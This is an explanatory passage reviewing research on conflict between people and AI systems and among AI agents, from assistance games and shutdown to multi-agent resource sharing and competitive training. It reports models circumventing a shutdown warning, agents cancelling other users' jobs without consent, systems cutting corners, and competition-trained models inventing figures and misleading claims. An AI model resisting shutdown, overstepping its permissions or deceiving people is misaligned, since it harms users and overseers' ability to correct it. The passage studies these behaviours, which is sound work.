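If the assistant always asks and the user can't see which program it has, the user's best policy is to agree only on a new system. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones. This serves the user's interests, even though the user might see it as disobedience. If the assistant could tell the user which program it had, the user could make every decision and get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. However, Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can sometimes make the best policy less deferential.

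Asking also takes time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free human feedback among the assumptions behind the original result, along with a rational human and a one-round game. In the letter example, deferring to a manager who never errs adds 4 to the payoff, so a helpful agent shouldn't ask if answering lowers the manager's payoff by more than 4.

### What happens when the system has finished learning?

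Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit. If the robot can learn from other sources what people want, it may do best to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and the Berkeley centre of Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. The institute objects that once a system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

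This does no harm if the system has learned the right lesson, but it is dangerous if the system has become confident of the wrong one, like the agent in the last row of the confidence table. Uncertainty therefore gives designers time to correct mistakes, but they still need a learning method that eventually reaches the right conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually have settled goals rather than uncertain ones, in which case the incentive to defer may never have existed.

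Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He compares an AI system to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, then prefer to stop because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful.

The letter example shows when this works. Suppose the manager errs 10% of the time and says no. The confidence of an agent that was 60% confident should drop to 14%, which gives sending the letter an expected value of about −7, so the agent should stop for its own reasons. An agent that was 99% confident should still be 92% confident and would send the letter if it could. Thorstad's argument is stronger when people can convey that a catastrophe is possible, since even a small chance of one could then outweigh the agent's confidence.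 But it still works only if the system cares about the harm and treats the warning as informative.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown outranked everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to request problems.

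Much of this apparent resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear priorities, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. The experiment is weak evidence about what newer models would do if complying clearly conflicted with their objectives.

Other researchers want deference that doesn't depend on the system being uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes splitting a system's reward into five parts in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last. Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because an agent indifferent to running longer will pass up work it could have done with the extra time.

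### Same goal, different conclusions

People and AI systems can also clash because they have reached different conclusions, without anyone deferring or refusing to defer. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) defines human-AI conflict as a difference in observation, interpretation or action. A difference in observation typically leads to one in interpretation and then in action, but the conflict can also begin at either of the later stages.

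In the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the pilots and the flight-control software worked against each other. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the software treated this as a danger of stalling and pushed the nose down. The pilots could tell that the plane was descending and tried to pull the nose up. Both responses were meant to keep the plane in the air, and the software's would have been reasonable if the sensor reading had been correct.

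Wen proposes measuring each kind of difference as a distance. If the system's reading is *x*_A and the person's is *x*_H, the distance on one variable is *d* = |*x*_A − *x*_H|, and the severity of the conflict is *e*^*d* − 1. The distance is useful because an alarm can track whether it is growing. The severity score is less convincing because it depends on the units unless the analyst first puts all readings on a common scale. A gap of 2 degrees scores 6.4, but the same gap written as 20 tenths of a degree scores about 485 million.

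A person and an AI system can come into conflict because they interpret the same information differently, and better sensors would not prevent this. Suppose a loan officer and a scoring system both see that a firm rates 8 out of 10 for sales growth and 3 out of 10 for cash reserves. The system gives growth a weight of 0.8 and reserves 0.2, for a score of 7. The officer uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for a score of 4.5. If the bank lends to firms that score at least 6, the system recommends the loan and the officer refuses it.

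Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, call such cases "reasonable disagreements" because both sides can justify their conclusions. In their theory, the person's response depends on how they think of the system. An officer who sees it as a tool will treat the disagreement as a technical matter and might check which weights better predicted past repayments, while one who sees it as a teammate may feel that it is being unsupportive or overstepping its role. Research on human teams calls the first kind of disagreement *task conflict* and the second *relationship conflict*. Task conflict can turn into relationship conflict when someone takes a disagreement as personal criticism.

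Matthews and colleagues suggest that a system that can discuss its reasoning could help settle the second kind of conflict. Otherwise, people often ignore the system. But a friendly discussion can also persuade an officer of the wrong answer, as it did many students in the experiments with a chatbot adviser. Dialogue should therefore supplement the check against past repayments, not replace it. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is preliminary because there has been little research on social conflict with AI systems. It deliberately excludes systems that scheme to avoid human control.

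### When the system's reward is not the human's aim

In all these cases, the two sides could agree if each had the other's information and both reasoned well about it. The pilots and the software would have done the same thing with a correct reading. Sharing information is not enough to resolve the conflict if the system's specified reward differs from what people want. This often happens because designers can't foresee or measure everything that matters. Even a system that can predict exactly what its user wants may then do something else.

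Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the conflict between a person and an AI system as a strategic game in which each pursues its own reward, even at the other's expense. They call a system *weakly strategic* if its reward differs from people's aims, which can happen in any routine application. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 that they did not know whether such systems would ever exist.

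Some researchers suggest that a strongly strategic system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well aligned it is. A system whose objectives are close to its user's loses little if the user changes its decision, whereas a badly aligned system loses a lot. But counting questions would be a poor test, because a badly aligned system could ask only about decisions where it already agreed with the user or had little to lose. The user would have to consider which decisions it asked about.

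### The review game

A weakly strategic system is enough to create a lasting conflict. Suppose the bank's system now reads each firm's accounts and writes a report for the loan officer. It can take care, or cut corners by skimming the accounts. The officer can trust the report or review it against the accounts. The vendor trained the system on a measure that rewards reports the bank accepts and subtracts the cost of computing time. In each cell, the officer's payoff comes first and the system's second:

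| | System cuts corners | System takes care |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer trusts** | −2, 5 | 4, 3 |
| **Officer reviews** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A careful report that the officer trusts is worth 4 to the officer. Reviewing takes time worth 1 but catches and fixes any careless work, so an officer who reviews always ends up with 3. The system does best if it skims and the officer doesn't notice, and worst if the officer sends a skimmed report back.

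No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the system always takes care, the officer does better by trusting it. But if the officer always trusts it, the system does better by taking less care. The officer then does better by reviewing its work, which makes care the better choice for the system, and the cycle repeats.

In the only equilibrium, both vary their behaviour unpredictably. If the officer reviews a fraction *r* of reports, cutting corners earns the system 5(1 − *r*) + *r* = 5 − 4*r* on average, while taking care earns it 3. These are equal when *r* is 1/2. If the system cuts corners on a fraction *q* of reports, trusting it earns the officer −2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 6*q* on average, while reviewing earns 3. These are equal when *q* is 1/6. The officer therefore reviews half the reports and the system still cuts corners on one in six, so one report in twelve is both careless and unreviewed.

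Each side averages 3. If the system always took care and the officer always trusted it, the officer would get 4 and the system would still get 3, so the conflict leaves the officer worse off and benefits no one. Their interests are opposed over whether the officer should check, because the vendor's measure counts computing time but not bad loans. They are not competing for a budget or any other scarce resource, and the vendor did not design the system to harm the bank. The system also doesn't need to deceive anyone about its goals or resist control for this conflict to arise.

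A harsher penalty for careless work can backfire. Suppose the vendor lowers the system's payoff from 1 to −3 when the officer catches a skimmed report. The officer then needs to review only a quarter of reports to make the system's expected payoff the same for careful and careless work. The system still skims one report in six, because that fraction depends on the officer's payoffs, which haven't changed. With fewer reviews, the share of reports that are both skimmed and unreviewed rises from one in twelve to one in eight.

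Making reviews less burdensome works better. If a review lowers the officer's payoff by 0.3 instead of 1, the officer does better by reviewing once the system cuts corners on more than one report in twenty. The bank could also commit itself to reviewing a random 51% of reports, even when the system seems reliable. The system would then always do better by being careful, and the officer's payoff would average about 3.5. But the officer would be tempted to skip reviews that never found anything, so the bank would have to enforce the rule.

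Like the earlier games at the loan desk, this one assumes that the system's choices respond to the payoffs. Training can make them do so, though the system may swing between care and carelessness instead of settling at one in six.

The vendor could end the conflict by changing the reward. If the system earned 2 instead of 5 for a skimmed report that went unreviewed, it would do best by being careful whether or not the officer reviewed the report, and the officer could trust every report. But the vendor would first need a way to tell a skimmed report from a careful one without having someone review it.

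## What happens when people's AI agents need the same scarce resource?

A better reward would end the conflict in the review game, because the reward is the only source of that conflict. It would not end a conflict between two AI agents whose users need the same scarce resource. Suppose the bank has £500,000 left to lend this month, and a bakery and a garage each send an AI agent to apply for £400,000. Even if both agents do exactly what their firms want, at least one firm will get less than it asked for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that aligning each agent with its own user can't prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge.

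### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The same work sorts failures among AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it, as when two agents working for the bakery each assume that the other has sent the accounts. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals cause avoidable waste. In the mixed-motive game at the loan desk, if the bakery's and the garage's agents both hold out for £400,000 until the month ends, neither firm gets a loan, although £250,000 each would have helped them both. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as pricing agents at rival banks learning to keep interest rates high.

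Agents can fail to coordinate even when each is competent alone. In one experiment, a model trained on American driving rules pulled right to let an ambulance through, while a model trained on Indian rules pulled left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. As an example of collusion, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

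An unequal split is not a conflict in this sense. If the bakery gets £400,000 and the garage £100,000, no other division would help the garage without hurting the bakery. The firms are competing over who gets the money, whereas conflict and miscoordination waste some of it.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured this waste in 77 scenarios and four environments, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, several users needed a resource that could not satisfy all of them. The researchers compared a coordinator, meaning a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. They tested both Claude models below in every environment:

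| Shared resource | Score | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (25 scenarios) | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Software release deadline (3) | Value of changes released, as a share of the best plan | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar (24) | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |
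| Group order or booking (25) | Runs that honoured one user's particular request | 88%, 44% | 75%, 37% |

The gap comes from dividing the users among separate agents. Scarcity alone can't explain it, because the resource was equally scarce in both arrangements.

In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds they together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours, while most of the jobs need 15. Unless somebody stops some of them early, nearly all end up about a third done, and unfinished jobs score nothing. Across all the computing scenarios, teams whose agents could not message each other reached 7% of the best possible score with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

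Agents in larger teams were less likely to act on the problem. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's tried to change a job at some point, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of 16. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams with a shared goal, although the larger teams also faced different sets of jobs.

Some agents went to the other extreme and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. It required no hacking, because the system's rules let any agent cancel any job. Although the affected users would probably have objected, runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario because it freed part of the budget.

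### How much of the gap is rivalry?

A coordinator is impartial and has every user's information in one place. Comparing it with a team isn't enough to separate the effects of these two advantages, but the way the teams failed gives some clues.

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, and an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment to make room. Opus 5's agents were too reluctant to move other patients, although rival agents would be expected to do so too readily. When a patient's first call contained all the relevant facts and the team still missed the deadline, Opus 5's agents had booked the patient for a later day 75% of the time. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered alternatives such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

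In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts were scattered across several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to move a routine test. His daughter later phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given him an antibiotic, which means he needs the test that day. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team trailed the coordinator by only 4 percentage points when the facts came together, but by 36 when they were scattered. With Opus 5, though, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run for 80% of the patients who got no timely appointment in the scattered scenarios.

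The group orders are even harder to explain by rivalry, because some of the requests were concessions. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease has left a note saying he will make do with two cheap side dishes for dinner so that his colleagues can have full meals. His plan costs $91.90 of a $92 budget, and the team only has to accept it. Across these scenarios, the agent placing the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but had it in its working context in only 47% to 67%. Agents with the request in context honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the others.

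In 65% to 77% of the group-order runs, an agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. In more than half of the Claude runs, an agent also made an unsupported claim about a person, according to an AI judge whose labels Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human labels. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour caused the gap.

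Most of the waste therefore looks like failed coordination, but the scenarios made serious rivalry unlikely. In the computing example, one researcher says that Friday would be fine, and another says the agent can drop as many jobs as necessary. In the software scenarios, each agent's notes include an instruction to help release the most valuable set of changes, not just its own user's. Users who insisted on winning, or who told their agents to exaggerate, would probably create more conflict than occurred in these experiments. The clinic results may also overstate the gap, because the researchers selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

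A coordinator doesn't end the competition either, because even the best plan for the computing budget leaves out about two-thirds of the requested work. A researcher whose jobs come last might prefer a loyal agent that pushes for their jobs to run, although everyone would be worse off if all the researchers chose such agents.

### Similar agents crowd into the same place

Agents can also waste a shared resource because they think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups repeatedly choose between two identical roads. If *n* of *N* travellers take a road, the trip takes

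*t* = 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

so everyone needs 60 minutes if the travellers divide equally. In the main condition, a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, then warned that many drivers might switch to it.

Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini reacted so strongly to the warning that about 96% of them used the same road, and their trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it alone had switched. The agents were therefore failing at their own goals as well as the group's. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

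Groups of 20 people who got the same message stayed close to an equal split. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads in balance. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided:

| AI agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 minutes | – | 62 minutes |
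| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, which is close to what happened. The people knew that some of the other players were AI systems but guessed the number badly. They seem to have simply stayed on the fast road, and did not need to outwit the agents. If the agents had been travelling for clients, the clients would have been worse off for delegating.

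The result depends heavily on the model. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved towards the crowded road after the warning, but their average trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes. Letting GPT-5.4 mini agents reason before choosing cut their average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the crowding.

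*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a follow-up with two computer servers, which tested whether small differences between agents would spread them across the servers. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. One server had just recovered from a failure and could handle six jobs, and the other could handle two. Agents that saw a record of the recovery mostly chose the larger server. When all nine did so, six jobs finished and the smaller server sat idle. Each agent had a 6/9 chance of success, but any one agent that switched to the smaller server alone would have been certain to succeed.

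If each agent had independently picked the larger server with a probability of about 0.74, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models reached that level. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sol did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none, so the improvement came from the difference between the agents.

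Claude Haiku 5.5 and Luna did not use the random numbers, and instructions for using them had mixed effects. One rule sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server and let the others choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6.0 jobs to 7.3. It lowered Luna's from 6.3 to 5.3, because many of the Luna agents that could choose also went to the smaller server.

Variety among agents does not always reduce overload. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. A mix of different models that adjusted to experience overloaded the resource more often than simple identical agents did when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when there was room for more.

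Despite the title, the experiment varied the agents' diversity and learning, not the models' individual ability, and all the models were tiny by current standards. Johnson also cites a separate check in which larger commercial models did worse. The comparison favours the simple agents when the resource is scarce, because Johnson set their average demand to equal the resource's capacity, while the other agents acted on forecasts of demand. Counting only overloads also hides underuse. In the version where agents formed groups, only three or four of the seven used the resource on average, even when there was room for more.

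### Do people treat AI partners as fair game?

People may also be more willing to take advantage of an AI agent than of another person. Researchers often study this with a *public goods game*, in which members of a group pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. If the pot grows by 20% and four members share it, a member who pays in £1 loses 70p overall, while the group receives £1.20. Members therefore have a financial reason to pay nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone pays in.

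*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports such a game with 236 people, in groups of three people and one bot. Some groups were told the bot was a person and others that it was an AI system, but this made no significant difference to how much people cooperated. People who believed they had an AI teammate felt slightly less pressure to conform to the group. They saw only the group's total contributions, so they could not single out the AI teammate.

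In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, people can target their partner directly. Each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both lose if both try it. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), a study of 402 people playing this game, cites earlier research in which people exploited AI partners more than human ones and cooperated with them less. Communication may help, as it did in the online game described in *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*. Trust in that game was less stable in teams with clashing motives.

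### Leads, priority orders and procedures

In the computing scenarios, adding a team lead raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the team's size and the lead's powers. The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and the other agents were told that it had the final say. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. This comparison favors the lead because it was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

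A lead could also make things worse. In the hardest software scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes on a single testing machine, but only 105 minutes remained before the release. The best plan was to drop the least urgent change. The table shows the value released as a share of that plan:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
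| Team told the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, with the last change withdrawn | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, with the last change withdrawn | 95% | 96% |

The last four rows rest on only four or five runs each, so small differences between them mean little. But Opus 5's improvement from 65% to 97% is large, and it didn't require changing whom the agents served. Once those agents knew whose change mattered most, they could give way. Sonnet 5's agents also needed to be told that the last change was out.

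In the clinic, clearer procedures worked better than the coordinator. The most effective procedures required every agent to avoid putting off an urgent patient with an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book the patient before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The researchers did not give the coordinator these instructions, which might have improved its results too.

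House rules helped less with the group orders. They required agents to consult everyone before ordering and to get permission before changing another person's items. With these rules, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 58% of runs, up from 44% but still far below the coordinator's 88%. In more than 90% of the changes that went against another user's request, that user's agent still had not sent any message to the agent making the change beforehand.

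Letting only a lead place the order did not help either. When the researchers reran orders that had failed, 47% of Opus 5's succeeded with a lead, compared with 46% when nothing changed. With a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73% succeeded. For Sonnet 5, the check raised the rate from 30% to 62%. The check worked better than the house rules or the lead because it didn't leave reading the messages up to the agent.

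All these remedies need somebody with authority over the shared resource, such as a release manager or the company that runs the ordering platform. When agents work for people who don't know each other, there may be no such authority. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Nobody is in charge of all the restaurants, and an assistant that tries to book only one table may not get it if other assistants have already reserved them all.

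### Paying others to give way

Agents without a common manager could make binding agreements instead. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that transfer reward from one agent to another depending on what each does. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects while the other cooperates must pay it 1.5:

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
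|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both end up with a payoff of −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each agent, so both have a reason to sign it even though neither cares about the other.

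Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will reach the outcome with the highest total reward if they can see everything relevant and propose any contract of this kind. They also tested this in simulations, including one in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Nobody gains directly from cleaning, but an agent that wants apples can give another agent some of its own reward for doing it. Agents trained with a method designed for such contracts did about as well as a single controller, or better.

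Paying agents for results avoids some of the work of writing a contract that dictates their actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that agents might have to specify such a contract for every combination of actions in every situation, and do the work of writing one at every step. AI agents would then face the problem of incomplete contracts, as people do.

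Payments between real users would still be difficult. A researcher with urgent jobs could compensate one who can wait until Friday, but they would have to use something they both value, such as a share of next week's budget, because reward points transferred inside the software would mean nothing to them. In the simulations, agents can't break a contract because the software changes their rewards automatically. Real users would need someone to detect violations and enforce payment. Logs can show who cancelled a job, but not whether an agent lied about how urgent its own job was.

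A contract can also divide the gains very unequally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent that proposes the contract could charge the other agent a signing fee of 1. The other agent would then end up with −2, the same as without a contract, while the proposer would end up with 0 and keep the entire gain of 2 from cooperation.

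## Can competing for customers, votes or survival change what an AI system aims at?

The agents that shared a road or a computing budget competed to meet objectives they already had. Competition can also change an AI system's objectives, because developers may train a system on whatever behavior beat its rivals, and customers may abandon the systems that lose. Winning behavior then becomes more common, even if users or the public would reject it.

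Suppose the vendor of the bank's scoring system trains a language model to write sales pitches. The model writes two pitches, a simulated buyer picks one, and the vendor trains the model on the winner. If a share *z* of the pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*, the share of false pitches among the winners is

*z*′ = *z* + *z*(1 − *z*)(2*w* − 1)

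With *z* at 2% and *w* at 60%, the share rises to 2.4%. If the model learns to reproduce that share and the vendor repeats the process, about 11% of pitches are false after ten rounds. The vendor never asked for false claims and may not know about them. But if buyers usually saw through false claims, *w* would be below one half and the same process would remove them.

### An experiment with simulated customers and voters

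*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

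El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to produce the message that most of the audience preferred, and the losing message is discarded. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. It minimises

−log *π*(*m*ᵧ | *a*) − Σᵢ log *π*(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

where *π* is the probability the model assigns to a text, *a* is the source material, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two messages, *m*ᵧ is the winner, and *t*ᵢ is the thoughts of audience member *i*. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for several kinds of harmful conduct.

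The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these percentages measure different things. The first means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The second is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The two figures also come from different training runs. So do the election figures, which pair a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism from Qwen. The next table matches gains and harms from the same run:

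| Task | Model and training | Contests won against untrained version | Conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented figures | 5.70% | 6.97% |
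| | | | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% | 1.37% |

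The clearest result is that invented figures almost tripled in Qwen's social media posts (the 188.6% rise in disinformation in the abstract). Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training. The sales result is much weaker. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds Llama had the same rate of misleading claims, 2.54%, before and after text feedback, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other round. Qwen's misleading claims increased although it barely sold more, so they do not seem to have been a side effect of selling more.

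The labels also cover a wide range of conduct. "Disinformation" meant any figure not in the source, such as a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. A pitch counted as misleading if it might break US consumer protection law. One such pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language included phrases such as "take back", which aren't necessarily false. El and Zou count it as misaligned because it oversimplifies and divides, but a candidate's supporters might disagree.

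All the models had instructions to stay true to the source material, but most kinds of harmful conduct still increased. The experiment can't show how much these instructions helped, because El and Zou did no training without them. A likely reason they were not enough is that the audience saw only the messages, so a simulated customer could not penalise a pitch for departing from the product description.

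Real audiences may react differently. The sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, and because one model simulated them all, they may have similar tastes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with profiles listing only age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lived in a city, and the trained models still won more often. Misleading claims rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%. Invented figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

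El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches Llama wrote before and after training on text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so simulated customers seem to be a reasonable guide to which pitches sell. This does not show that false claims made the pitches persuasive, and El and Zou ran no similar check for elections or social media.

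### Related experiments from 2026

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the general finding with reinforcement learning. Models trained only to persuade began to misbehave without being told to, and safeguards reduced the misbehavior.

Misconduct can also appear without any training to compete. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing businesses for separate principals. The set-up was not designed to provoke misconduct, but 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or after receiving one themselves. More capable models were no less likely to send them. All the runs took place in one competitive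 setting, so it is unclear whether agents without rivals would have been more honest.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) instead studied the effect of instructions to pursue profit, using 3,600 trials with fictional companies. It warns that such instructions can make models more permissive. El and Zou's results are closer to a change of objective, in that training changes the model itself, whereas a company can delete an instruction. But they tested the trained models only on the kind of task they had trained them for, so the models may not have become less honest in general.

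### Would natural selection favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a broader argument about which AI systems survive over many generations. It can be set out in six steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another (*variation*).
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy or modify them (*retention*).
3. Some versions spread more than others (*differential fitness*).
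4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems, and competition may make it the main influence on what they are like.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The first three steps are the conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed for natural selection. They don't require genes or reproduction, and the sales pitches in the earlier example meet them.

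Hendrycks supports the fourth step by arguing that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are harder to understand and predict. A careful developer can't stop this trend alone, because rivals can take its customers by releasing systems built with less care.

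In the fifth step, "selfish" behaviour means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may earn more and attract more users. A system that a company can't easily switch off is more likely to survive than one that it can switch off easily. Hendrycks considers how altruism evolves in nature, such as through helping relatives or returning favours, but doubts that these mechanisms would make AI systems treat people well.

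### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. The conditions show that selection is happening, but not which traits it favours. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

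Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied, modified and released. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers have reasons to remove systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, so such traits should usually be a disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and began to reproduce and compete without human control.

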